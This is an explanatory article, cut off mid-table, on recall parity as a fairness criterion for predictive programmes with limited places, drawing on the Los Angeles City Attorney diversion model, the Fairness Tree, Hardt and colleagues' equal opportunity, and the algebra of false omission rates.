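# Recall parity as a fairness criterion for programmes that can serve only a few of those in need

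## What kind of programme is this about, and how can it go wrong?

Recall parity is a fairness criterion for public programmes that use a predictive model to choose whom to help and can serve only a small share of the people who need them. A programme satisfies it when people in need have the same chance of getting a place whichever protected group they belong to (a group defined by race, sex, age or a similar attribute). Most of the argument about prediction in criminal justice has concerned punitive uses, such as denying bail to people with high risk scores. Recall parity is meant for programmes in which a high score leads to an offer of help. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues argued for it in *Case Study* (2020), which describes their work with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office.

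### The Los Angeles programme

The office handles misdemeanours, the less serious criminal offences, and sees many of the same people repeatedly. Many of them are homeless, addicted or mentally ill, and prosecution has done little to stop them coming back. The office therefore set up a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion unit to try individual plans. Each plan connects the person with suitable social services, and it might divert the case out of prosecution, stay a sentence or attach conditions to a plea. Prosecutors must decide very soon after a booking, the caseload is heavy and some records are on paper, so staff can seldom research a person's history and draw up a good plan once the case has arrived. They wanted to write the plans in advance, ready for use if the person came back. Each plan takes a good deal of work, and the team settled on 150 as a number the unit could reasonably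 manage.

To choose the 150, Rodolfa and colleagues built a model from the office's records for 1995 to 2017. The records had no single identifier for each person, so the team matched names, birth dates, addresses and licence numbers to link about 2.5 million cases to about 1.5 million people. They kept the people with more than one earlier case or booking and trained models to predict which of them would have a new jail booking or a new City Attorney case within six months, testing each model on a later period than the one it was trained on. They chose a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its most useful inputs included a person's age, the number of recent offences on record and the time since the last contact with the system.

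The team tested the model on records from the first half of 2017, before the office had started using it. The pool held 415,614 people on 1 January, and 18,374 of them, or 4.4%, had a new case or booking by the end of June. Among the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 did, or 73%. The model also did well on events that had not yet happened when the team built it. Of the 150 people it ranked highest for the second half of 2017, 104 returned to the system. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an open-source toolkit for auditing models for bias, evidently describes the same project, without naming the city. It reports that the city's existing rule of thumb, which ranked people by how often they had recently been in the system, was right 43% of the time, which would be about 65 people out of 150.

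So the model is good by the standard a manager would normally apply, but it still leaves out nearly everybody. It found 109 of the 18,374 people who came back, or about 0.6%. Even a flawless model could have reached at most 0.8% of them, because there were only 150 places. The office can control who gets those places, and that choice can go badly wrong.

### The two-by-two table

"Need" here means only the outcome that the model predicts and the programme responds to, written Y = 1. In practice it is a recorded proxy, which in Los Angeles means a new booking or case. The proxy is a poor guide to who commits offences, since many offences never lead to an arrest and police enforce the law more heavily in some communities than in others. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the scores as a measure of criminality. They defend the choice by arguing that the office uses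 a plan only when the person has a new case, so a new case is the event the programme exists to respond to.

The people in the pool fall into four groups, according to whether they had the need and whether they were in the model's top 150. The published totals, with some subtraction, give the size of each group for January to June 2017.

| | In need (Y = 1) | Not in need (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
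| **Selected** | 109 true positives | 41 false positives | 150 |
| **Not selected** | 18,265 false negatives | 397,199 true negatives | 415,464 |
| **Total** | 18,374 | 397,240 | 415,614 |

The programme's capacity, k, is the number of people it can serve in a period, which is 150 here. The remaining measures are all fractions calculated from the cells.

| Measure | What it is | Los Angeles, January–June 2017 |
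|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the group that has the need | 18,374 / 415,614 = 4.4% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the programme selects | 150 / 415,614 = 0.04% |
| Precision | Of the people selected, the share who have the need | 109 / 150 = 72.7% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people selected, the share who do not have the need | 41 / 150 = 27.3% |
| Recall (true positive rate, sensitivity) | Of the people who have the need, the share selected | 109 / 18,374 = 0.6% |
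| False negative rate | Of the people who have the need, the share not selected | 18,265 / 18,374 = 99.4% |
| False omission rate | Of the people not selected, the share who have the need | 18,265 / 415,464 = 4.4% |
| False positive rate | Of the people without the need, the share selected | 41 / 397,240 = 0.01% |

The false negative rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both have the 18,265 missed people as their numerator. The false negative rate divides that number by the number of people in need, which gives the chance that a person in need was passed over. The false omission rate divides it by the number of people without a place, most of whom never needed one.

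An analyst who knows each person's group can calculate any of these measures separately for each group. Recall parity requires recall to be equal across the protected groups. A shortfall is usually expressed as the recall ratio, which is one group's recall divided by that of a reference group. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.5 means that a person in need in the first group was half as likely to get a place as one in the reference group. Hardt, Price and Srebro had already named equal true positive rates "equal opportunity" in 2016. Demographic parity instead requires equal selection rates, regardless of who is in need.

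A programme can change its recall ratio by using group-specific cut-offs, which set a separate score threshold or number of places for each group. It may then pass over someone in one group for someone with a lower score in another. The true positives lost this way, at fixed capacity, are called the "price of fairness". In Los Angeles, this was about three of the 109.

### Why the totals hide the problem

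A programme of this sort selects people by ranking them. The model gives each person a score between 0 and 1, staff sort the list by score, and the top k people get the places. The cut-off is the score of the person who gets the last place, so it is not fixed in advance.

Fixing k has a convenient consequence. Write N for the size of the pool, P for the number of people in need and t for the number of true positives. Once k is set, t determines everything else in the table. There are k − t false positives and P − t false negatives, and the measures for the whole pool are

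- precision = t / k
- recall = t / P
- accuracy = (N − P − k + 2t) / N

where accuracy is the share of all people whom the model sorted correctly. N, P and k are constants, so each measure rises when t rises and falls when t falls. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, a comparison of four programmes with limited places, note that a team which optimises one of the three has optimised the other two. Precision is the easiest to read. Accuracy is close to useless on this scale: the Los Angeles model scores 95.60%, and a model that selected nobody at all would score 95.58%.

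None of this holds for groups within the pool, because t is the total number of true positives and does not determine how they are divided between groups. Suppose the 18,374 people in need fell into two groups of 9,187. A list with 55 true positives from one group and 54 from the other would have a recall of about 0.6% in each. A list with 90 from one and 19 from the other would have recalls of 0.98% and 0.21%, a ratio of roughly five to one. Precision, recall and accuracy for the pool would be the same for both lists, so a manager who saw only those numbers would have no reason to prefer either.

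Real programmes show gaps of this kind. In Los Angeles, black and white people in need had similar chances of scoring among the top 150, while Hispanic people had considerably lower chances. In Johnson County, Kansas, where a mental health programme had room for 500 people at risk of a jail booking, Rodolfa and colleagues found that recall was about 50% higher for white people when they did not adjust the ranking.

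### Whom a mistake harms

Whether low recall in one group is a wrong depends on what the selected people receive. The best-known dispute in this field concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. That is a serious charge against a score that can keep people in jail, because a false positive can mean that someone loses their liberty over an offence they were not going to commit. When a score is used punitively like this, people are better off if it misses them.

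In an assistive use the positions are reversed. Workshop slides by Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023), *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, go through the four cells for diabetes screening. A patient who needs screening gains from getting it and is harmed by not getting it. For a patient screened without need, the result is "neutral-ish". The programme's administrator, however, sees unneeded screening as a waste of money, and may well care about it more than about the patients the programme missed. Which measure to watch therefore depends partly on whose interests the analyst is considering.

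Housing inspections raise the same difficulty. Saleiro and colleagues give them as an example of a punitive intervention, since an owner with violations faces fines and repair bills. Rodolfa and colleagues studied inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California, meant to protect the occupants, and treated the programme as assistive and measured recall. Both descriptions are right because an inspection punishes the landlord and helps the tenant, so an analyst has to decide which of them the fairness measure is for. Some interventions are hard to classify even when only one person is involved. Saleiro and colleagues also audited a system that picks out police officers for training or counselling before they have a harmful encounter with the public, and chose to track errors in both directions.

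### A decision tree for choosing the measure

When Saleiro and colleagues tried out their toolkit before its release, data scientists and policymakers complained that it offered too many measures and no way to connect them with the problem at hand. In response, the team worked with policymakers to design a decision tree, which they called the Fairness Tree. Rodolfa and colleagues used a version of it in Los Angeles, and *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide from the City of Amsterdam, reprints it in full.

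The user starts by choosing between fairness in representation and fairness in errors. Representation leads to demographic parity, or to equal numbers from each group if that is the aim. A user who chooses errors must next decide whether to trust the labels, meaning the recorded outcomes that stand in for need. If the user does not trust them, the criterion is counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. If the user trusts them, the next choice is between punitive and assistive uses.

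| Use | Whose treatment concerns the user most | What should be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone in the group | False positives divided by group size |
| Punitive | People who receive the intervention | False discovery rate |
| Punitive | People who did not warrant it | False positive rate |
| Assistive, can reach most people in need | Everyone in the group | False negatives divided by group size |
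| Assistive, can reach most people in need | People who receive no help | False omission rate |
| Assistive, can reach most people in need | People in need | False negative rate |
| Assistive, can reach only a small fraction | (no further choice) | Recall |

Los Angeles belongs in the bottom row, since 0.6% is clearly a "small fraction". Other cases are less clear, because the tree has no numerical cutoff. Saleiro and colleagues audited a programme at an HIV clinic that could offer extra support to about 10% of its patients, while about 10% of appointments had no follow-up. There were roughly as many places as people in need, which suggests the upper branch. But the audited model had a precision of only 24%, and recall equals precision when the number of places equals the number of people in need, so the clinic would have reached about a quarter of the people who were going to drop out of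 care.

Even in the Los Angeles case, the tree did not immediately settle which metric to use. In 2018 Saleiro and colleagues followed the tree's assistive branch for the 150 places, ruled out the false negative rate because the programme was so small, and audited the model for equal false omission rates. Two years later a team that again included Rodolfa and Ghani rejected the false omission rate too and chose recall.

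Ghani and colleagues call the Fairness Tree a starting point for a conversation among modellers, policymakers and the people whom the decisions affect. In the exercises in *Fairness Tree Workshop* (Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa, 2023), participants play the different parties to a child welfare investigation, a rental assistance scheme or a tax audit. They may well arrive at different measures, and the tree helps them find where their answers diverged. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) raises an objection to a similar tree by Ruf and Detyniecki. In a loan approval case, a user who wants to widen access to credit arrives at demographic parity, which can leave the borrowers worse off in the long run. Different answers would have led to a measure that protected them. A tree of this kind is only as good as the user's reasons for each answer, and it does not supply those reasons.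 The objection also applies to the Fairness Tree. Still, others have found its distinction between assistive and punitive uses useful, and *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies it to the evaluation of language models.

### When a false positive is harmless, and when it is not

The assistive branch does not count false positives. Rodolfa and colleagues thought this was safe in Los Angeles because the office acts on a plan only if the person comes back. Once the programme was running, the plan for someone who had no new case would stay in a file, and nobody would contact that person or tell them that a model had picked them out. Staff would have done some unnecessary work, though perhaps not all of it would be wasted, since someone who returned in the seventh month would count as a false positive but might still find a plan waiting.

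The same arrangement limits stigma, which the team considered. Having a plan also does not mark a person out, because the office would ideally prepare one for every case. But the list itself names people who a model predicts will be arrested again, and it could do real damage if another agency got hold of it. The team acknowledged this danger and worked with the organisations involved to prevent misuse of the system.

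They also assumed that the plans help the people who get them. They based this on long conversations with the City Attorney's Office and on their reading of the research, and said that the office should test it regularly once the programme was running. The case for equal recall depends heavily on this assumption. If the plans make no difference, people without one lose nothing, and how the places are divided among the groups hardly matters. If some plans do harm, for instance by tying a plea to conditions that the person is likely to break, then the true positives are the people harmed, and equal recall would only spread that harm evenly among the groups.

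Many assistive programmes lack the first safeguard, because they go out and find people. Outreach to someone at risk of a jail booking, as in Johnson County, has to begin before the booking happens. Colleges similarly use early warning systems to flag students at risk of dropping out, so that an adviser can step in. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues studied such systems in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), using records from a public college in Ontario. (In their paper a "positive" is a student who succeeds, so their false positives are the struggling students whom the system misses.) In their composite example, a nineteen-year-old who is the first of her family to go to college appears on an adviser's list largely because of her postcode, her source of funding and her parents' education. She is managing well, but the message she gets from the college is that she does not belong. An international student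 who is struggling in his third language is not flagged, because international students completed their courses at high rates in the past. McConvey and colleagues also point to a lack of good evidence that the interventions keep students enrolled, which puts the second assumption in doubt as well.

Flagging a student who doesn't need help insults her and, because k is fixed, takes a place that someone in need could have had. The lost place lowers the number of true positives, and so lowers recall, but the insult doesn't affect recall. A college that checked only recall parity could therefore pass even if one group of students received most of the mistaken flags. To find that out, it would also have to compare false positives across the groups.

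## What is equality of opportunity in prediction, and what does it mean when places are few?

A college that equalised both recall and the false positive rate across groups of students would satisfy a criterion called equalized odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion and a weaker one, equal opportunity, which requires only equal recall. Recall parity is equal opportunity applied to a programme with few places. The formula is the same, but some of the arguments for it come from lending, where a lender can approve every good applicant, and those arguments change when places are scarce.

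### The two definitions

Let Y be the true outcome, A the person's protected group and Ŷ the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. In the loan example, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. Equalized odds requires, for any two groups a and b,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

For y = 1 the two sides are true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. For y = 0 they are false positive rates, so people who would default also have the same chance of a loan in every group. Equal opportunity keeps only the first condition:

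Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1).

Hardt and colleagues think of Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. A bank that satisfies equality of opportunity gives applicants who would repay the same chance of approval whatever their race, but it may still approve future defaulters of one race more often than those of another. A bank can usually meet this criterion by giving each group its own score cut-off. Equalized odds may also require a lottery among applicants with middling scores.

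### Why not equal approval rates?

Hardt and colleagues proposed their criteria as a replacement for demographic parity, which many technical papers were using. They made two objections to demographic parity and credited both to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

One problem with demographic parity is that it requires equal approval rates but doesn't restrict who gets approved within each group. A bank could choose carefully among applicants from one group and almost at random among those from another, and still satisfy demographic parity as long as the rates matched. This can happen without any intent to harm, simply because the bank has little data on the second group. Good borrowers in that group then lose loans to people who will default.

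The other objection to demographic parity is that it can forbid perfectly accurate decisions. If repayment rates differ between groups and a bank approves exactly the people who would repay, approval rates will differ too, which violates demographic parity. Equal opportunity always allows these decisions, because the true positive rate is 100% in every group. Hardt and colleagues add that their criterion becomes easier to satisfy as prediction improves, so improving the model can serve both fairness and accuracy.

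### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria using 301,536 TransRisk credit scores from 2003. TransRisk is the credit agency TransUnion's version of the FICO score, which American lenders commonly use, and its scores run from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white.

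They then imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, roughly the chance at the commonly used cut-off score of 620. For this lender, one bad loan wipes out the profit on about four and a half good ones. They worked out the most profitable cut-offs under each of five rules.

| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own break-even cut-off | 100% |
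| Race-blind | Use one cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approve the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less well for the minority groups. The lender could not use its better information about white applicants, and had to sort every group as badly as the one whose defaults were hardest to predict. The race-blind rule cost almost nothing, but among people who would not have defaulted, it gave black people a much worse chance of a loan than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed that disadvantage.

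These percentages illustrate the criteria and do not estimate what a real bank would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because a higher default rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. The chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

The study also illustrates their main argument about incentives. A lender that cares only about profit may not find it worthwhile to predict well for a small group, and the good borrowers in that group then go without loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in others. If it cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones, it has to lend to more bad ones and absorb the losses. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce the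 uncertainty by collecting better data.

### Oblivious criteria and their limit

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if an auditor can check it from the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the prediction alone. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity are all oblivious. The auditor does not need to know which facts the model uses or why they are related to the outcome, which is convenient because firms often keep their models secret. But Hardt and colleagues also described two situations that most people would judge differently and proved that no oblivious test can distinguish them.

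In one of them, group membership is itself related to repayment, with 88% of one group repaying and 12% of the other. The lender also has the applicant's financial history, which is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines this history with a bonus for belonging to the group that repays more often, or for a stand-in such as the language the applicant speaks at home, which looks like profiling.

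In the other situation, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, and a lender who uses it does not seem to discriminate directly. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the outcome, the group and the most accurate score have the same joint distribution as in the profiling case. An oblivious test must therefore pass both scores or fail both.

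The scores in both cases fail equalized odds, and the correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the favoured group's scores. This removes the profiling in one case, but in the wealth case it gives an applicant from that group a lower score than an equally wealthy one from the poorer group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Even with access to the model's inputs, an auditor could not tell the two cases apart without knowing what the inputs meant or making assumptions about what causes what.

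The recall ratio is oblivious too. In Los Angeles, it showed that the unadjusted ranking was less likely to reach Hispanic people in need, but not whether the model was relying on a stand-in for ethnicity or on differences in people's records that really do predict a new booking. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their criteria to find problems that deserve investigation, and warn against treating them as proof of fairness or unfairness.

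### From loans to a short list

Rodolfa and colleagues cite equal opportunity when they justify measuring recall in Los Angeles. There, Y = 1 is a misfortune that gives a person a claim to help, whereas a borrower qualifies for a loan by being a good risk. The algebra is the same, and the criterion makes sense in both settings as long as selection is good for the people with Y = 1.

Scarcity matters more, because when places are few, even perfect prediction does not guarantee recall parity. A lender with a perfect model would approve all the good borrowers and nobody else, so recall would be 100% in every group. But the Los Angeles office would have 18,374 correctly identified people for 150 places, and it could give all 150 to members of a single group without making a false positive. It would still need a rule for sharing out the places, even if that were just a lottery among the 18,374.

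Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that once a programme has filled its places, it can select more people from one group only by selecting fewer from another. A common complaint about group fairness criteria is that they "level down". For example, a cancer clinic with no limit on capacity could equalise recall by missing more cancers in the group it serves best, which would help nobody. But when capacity is fixed and the programme fills every place, a place that one group loses goes to somebody in another group.

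Goethals and colleagues prove that equalising recall across groups makes the lowest group's recall as high as possible. If some group's recall is above the lowest, the programme can raise the minimum by moving a little capacity from that group to the group with the lowest recall. It can keep doing so until all the recalls are equal. The proof assumes that recall rises with every extra place, which is reasonable in a small programme where most of the need is unmet, and that places can be divided finely enough to make the recalls match.

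Scarcity also weakens the argument about the burden of uncertainty. A lender's poor predictions reduce its profits, but the Los Angeles office writes 150 plans whatever the rule, so its costs hardly change. If it gives extra places to a group that its model predicts badly, it takes them from people in need in the other groups. The office could take on the burden itself by funding more plans, an option that Rodolfa and colleagues also put to it. Otherwise, the rule gives it no new reason to improve the model, because it already wanted to reach more people.

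### What equal recall guarantees

Rodolfa and colleagues say that the people served should be "representative of the distribution of need" across protected groups. Equal recall ensures this for some of the people on the list.

Write P_g for the number of people in need in group g and t_g for the number of true positives, so that the group's recall is t_g / P_g. If every group has the same recall R, then

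t_g = R × P_g.

Adding up the groups gives t = R × P for the whole pool, and dividing the first equation by the second gives

t_g / t = P_g / P.

Recall parity holds exactly when each group's share of the true positives, the people in need whom the programme serves, equals its share of all people in need. For example, a group with 40% of the people in need would have 40% of the true positives.

The list also contains false positives. Let k_g be the number of places that go to group g and q_g the precision in that group. Then t_g = q_g × k_g, and so

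k_g = R × P_g / q_g.

Recall parity gives each group places in proportion to its need divided by its precision. Each group's share of places matches its share of need only if precision is the same in every group. A group with lower precision needs more places to reach the same number of people in need, so its share of places is larger than its share of need. People in need in that group are still no more likely to get a place than those in other groups, because the extra places go to people who turn out not to need them.

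Suppose a programme has 160 places for 10,000 people in two groups. The smaller group has 2,000 members, of whom 600 (30%) are in need. The larger group has 8,000 members, of whom 400 (5%) are in need, and the model is worse at finding them. Precision falls as a group gets more places, because the programme has to select people further down that group's ranking. The table gives invented but consistent figures for three ways of sharing the places, with the smaller group first in each cell.

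| Rule | Places | True positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 120 and 40 | 84 and 24 | 70% and 60% | 14% and 6% |
| Equal recall | 80 and 80 | 60 and 40 | 75% and 50% | 10% and 10% |
| Demographic parity | 32 and 128 | 28 and 48 | 87.5% and 37.5% | 4.7% and 12% |

Under equal recall, the true positives split 60 to 40, as need does. The places split evenly, so the larger group, with 40% of the need, gets half of them. The formula gives the same even split, since 600 / 0.75 and 400 / 0.5 are both 800.

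Demographic parity selects 1.6% of each group. Four-fifths of the places go to the larger group, although three-fifths of the people in need are in the smaller one. People in need in the smaller group are well under half as likely to be selected as those in the larger group. The programme also reaches 76 people in need, compared with 100 under equal recall.

The objection that demographic parity loses true positives has less force here than in lending. With a perfect model, the programme could fill its 32 and 128 places entirely with people in need, because each group has more of them than it has places, so demographic parity would lose no true positives. But recall would be 5.3% in the smaller group and 32% in the larger, about six times as high. In a small programme with a very good model, the case against demographic parity therefore has to be that people in need have unequal chances of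 getting a place.

### The same idea from the allocation side

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, arrive at nearly the same criterion without starting from a classifier. They consider how to divide a fixed stock of a resource among groups, each of which contains "candidates", the people the resource is meant to reach. The division is fair if a candidate's chance of receiving a unit is the same in every group, within a chosen tolerance. They acknowledge the resemblance to Hardt and colleagues' criterion, and call their own definition minimal because it does not restrict how people who are not candidates are treated.

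The main example is the assignment of police officers to districts, where the candidates are offenders and they "receive" an arrest. Another is a job advertisement that should reach programmers in every demographic group equally often. The definition is the same whether or not candidates want what they receive.

The fair division depends on how well units of the resource reach candidates within a group, and Elzayn and colleagues study two extremes. With random discovery, every member of the group is equally likely to get a unit. A candidate's chance is the number of units divided by the size of the group, so fair shares are proportional to group size. With precision discovery, units go only to candidates until every candidate has one. If units are scarce, a candidate's chance is the number of units divided by the number of candidates, so fair shares are proportional to need.

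These are the two extremes of the formula above. A model that picks at random has a precision equal to the group's prevalence, and need divided by prevalence is the size of the group, so equal recall amounts to demographic parity. A perfect model has a precision of 1, so dividing by precision leaves need unchanged. Los Angeles is much closer to the perfect extreme. Dividing the 18,374 people in need by the precision of 72.7% gives about 25,000, which is much closer to the number in need than to the pool of 415,614 people. A list with equal recall there should follow need fairly closely unless precision differs a lot between the groups.

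The fairness criterion of Elzayn and colleagues can require a division of places that is not proportional to need. They find proportional division, which may seem simpler, implicit in earlier work on predictive policing. If one of two equally large districts has twice as many offenders and gets twice as many officers, and the officers stop people at random, an offender there is twice as likely to be caught as one in the other. An assistive programme would make a similar mistake if it divided places in proportion to need and ignored precision. People in need would then have the lowest chance of getting a place in whichever group the model predicted least precisely.

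Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) give a simple example in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*. A committee must divide two generators between two coastal villages before it knows where the next storm will strike. Each generator can supply one house. In any week, village A has a 40% chance of losing power in two houses, and village B has a 70% chance of losing power in three.

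| Generators in A and B | Houses supplied per week, on average | Chance for a house without power in A | Chance for a house without power in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1.4 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 and 1 | 1.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

The committee supplies the most houses by placing both generators in village B, which leaves village A with none. None of the three options gives every house an equal chance, but a lottery between them can. If the committee places one generator in each village with probability 80%, and both in B with probability 20%, every house without power has a 40% chance of getting one, and 1.16 houses are supplied on average. Village A then gets 0.8 generators on average and village B gets 1.2, a ratio of two to three. This is again the ratio of need divided by precision. An average of 0.8 houses in A need a generator each week, and a generator there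 is used 40% of the time, which gives 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. In B, 2.1 houses need one and a generator is used 70% of the time, which gives 2.1 / 0.7 = 3.

Elzayn and colleagues average a candidate's chance of being served over periods, whereas Donahue and Kleinberg measure the share of all people in need who are served. The results can differ widely when need fluctuates. Suppose a village has one generator, and one house loses power in the first week and nine in the second. A house's chance of getting the generator is 100% in the first week and 11% in the second, which averages 56%, but only two of the ten houses in need, or 20%, get it. Donahue and Kleinberg consider their measure more natural. It is also the better choice for a programme that draws up a new list every six months, because a high recall in a quiet period should not offset a low one in a period when many more people needed help.

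### Groups the model knows little about

In the credit-score study, equal opportunity looked milder than demographic parity because its cut-offs lay between the most profitable ones and those for demographic parity. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this order can reverse when capacity is strictly limited. They consider two groups with the same prevalence, where the model gives high scores to more people in one group. Ranking by score would favour that group. Equal recall selects the other group at a rate that is at least as high and usually higher, in which case it goes past demographic parity.

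Equal recall can greatly reduce the number of people in need whom a programme reaches. Suppose that two groups have 10,000 members each, of whom 500 are in need. In one group the model's precision is 80% however many places the group gets, and in the other the model does no better than chance, so its precision is 5%. With 170 places, equal recall requires 10 places for the first group and 160 for the second. The programme then reaches 8 people in need in each group, and the other 154 places go to people who do not need them. Giving all 170 places to the first group would reach 136 people in need, 8.5 times as many. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this ratio has no upper limit.

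Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker criterion, "achievable equal opportunity", which compares each group's true positives with the number the group would have if it received every place. In the example those maximums are 136 and 8.5, and the programme reaches half of each by giving each group 85 places, for about 72 true positives in all. They prove that with m groups and a flexible enough choice of models, the programme keeps at least 1/m of the true positives it could have without a fairness rule.

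This protection also has a drawback. Whenever precision stays constant as a group gets more places, the new criterion gives every group the same number of places, whatever its size or need. A group with 5,000 people in need would get no more places than a group with 500, so the people served correctly would no longer be spread across groups in proportion to need. A programme that knows so little about one group would do better to learn more about it, if it has the resources. Hardt and colleagues likewise advise adjusting the cut-offs in their own method only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

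## Why can a small programme not equalise false omission rates?

The false omission rate is the share of people without a place who turn out to need one. Rodolfa and colleagues rejected it as a measure of who misses out in Los Angeles, calling false omission rate parity "not meaningful for such a small program". They argued that each group's rate will be almost the same as its prevalence of need, and that a programme with so few places cannot equalise the rates. They did not prove either claim, but a little algebra can. The second claim depends on the sizes of the groups.

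### How little the rate moves

Let group g have N_g people, of whom P_g are in need, and let it receive k_g places, of which t_g go to people in need. Then

false omission rate = (P_g − t_g) / (N_g − k_g).

With no places, a group's false omission rate is P_g / N_g, its prevalence. Each place given to the group removes one person from the denominator and at most one from the numerator. When both numbers are in the thousands and there are few places, the fraction hardly changes, so the rate approaches prevalence as the number of places approaches zero.

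The size of the change is easy to find. Write p_g for prevalence, q_g for precision and s_g for the share of the group that gets a place. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N_g and rearranging gives

prevalence − false omission rate = s_g × (q_g − p_g) / (1 − s_g).

In a small programme the drop is therefore never much bigger than s_g. In Los Angeles, where s was 0.04%, the false omission rate was 4.40% and prevalence was 4.42%, a drop of 0.025 percentage points before rounding. A perfect model would have produced a drop of 0.035 points. If each person's return to the system were an independent chance event, the prevalence in a pool of that size would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 0.032 points, so chance alone can move the rate by more than the choice of the 150 people did.

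Knowing that someone in Los Angeles went without a plan barely helps predict whether they would come back. Their chance was 4.40%, compared with 4.42% for someone drawn at random from the pool.

### How many places parity would take

Suppose that group 1 has N people and prevalence p1, and that group 2 has a lower prevalence, p2. Helping people in need in group 2 would only widen the gap, because it would lower the rate that is already lower. The cheapest course is to leave group 2 alone, so that its rate stays at p2, and to give every place to group 1. If all k places there go to people in need, parity requires

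(N × p1 − k) / (N − k) = p2,

and solving for k gives

k = N × (p1 − p2) / (1 − p2).

If the model's precision is q, the top of the first fraction becomes N × p1 − q × k, and the answer becomes N × (p1 − p2) / (q − p2).

Suppose 6% of a group of 100,000 people are in need, compared with 4% of a second group. If every place went to the first group, equalising the false omission rates would take 2,084 places with perfect precision and 2,899 with 73% precision, roughly the Los Angeles figure. Even 2,899 is optimistic, because precision would fall as the programme worked down the ranking. With 150 places and perfect precision, the first group's false omission rate would fall from 6.00% to 5.86%, narrowing the gap from 2.00 percentage points to 1.86.

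The requirement looks even more demanding in terms of recall. To bring group 1's false omission rate down to p2, the programme must reach at least 1 − p2/p1 of the people in need in that group, which is a third of them here, before it helps anybody in group 2. Rodolfa and colleagues' published figures imply that need was about 1.6 times as prevalent among black people in the Los Angeles pool as among white people. To equalise false omission rates for those two groups, the office would have had to reach more than a third of the black people in need. Its 150 places would have been enough only if no more than about 410 of the 18,374 people in need were black.

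### Two ways to reach parity anyway

The formula contains N, so the bound is low when the group with the higher prevalence is small. Suppose group 1 has 5,000 people, 300 of them in need, and group 2 has 400,000 people, 16,000 of them in need. A programme with a flawless model can give 105 of its 150 places to group 1 and 45 to group 2. The false omission rates are then practically equal, at 3.98% and 3.99%. But recall is 35% in group 1 and 0.3% in group 2, so a person in need is more than a hundred times as likely to get a place if they belong to group 1. The claim that a small programme cannot equalise false omission rates is therefore a little too strong, because it sometimes can, though people in need then have very unequal chances of a place.

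The bound also assumes that the programme chooses people in group 2 at least as well as a lottery would. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) points out that a group's precision and its false omission rate always lie on opposite sides of its prevalence. A programme can therefore raise group 2's false omission rate by selecting people who are unlikely to be in need. Selecting someone who is not in need reduces the denominator, the number of people not selected, without changing the number of people in need who are missed.

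Suppose group 1 is again the group of 100,000 and group 2 has 400 people, 16 of them in need. The programme gives 133 places to people in group 2 who do not need them, which raises the false omission rate there to 16 / 267, or 5.99%. It gives the other 17 places to people in need in group 1, where the rate is then 5.98%. The two rates nearly match, but only 17 of the 150 places have gone to people in need, none of them in group 2.

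Baumann and colleagues prove that when the common false omission rate is higher than a group's prevalence, and the decision maker is free to choose how many people to select, the best rule for that group is to select the people with the lowest scores and pass over those with the highest. They call this an extreme form of unfairness within the group. An optimiser could produce such a rule even though nobody would design a programme this way on purpose. Under equal recall or demographic parity, the best policy is always to select the people with the highest scores in each group.

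### What an auditor would see

The table uses the earlier example of two groups of 100,000 people, with prevalences of 6% and 4%, and a flawless model used to fill 150 places. It compares three very different lists, with group 1's figure first in each cell.

| Places | Recall | False omission rate | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 0 | 2.5% and 0% | 5.86% and 4.00% | 1.46 |
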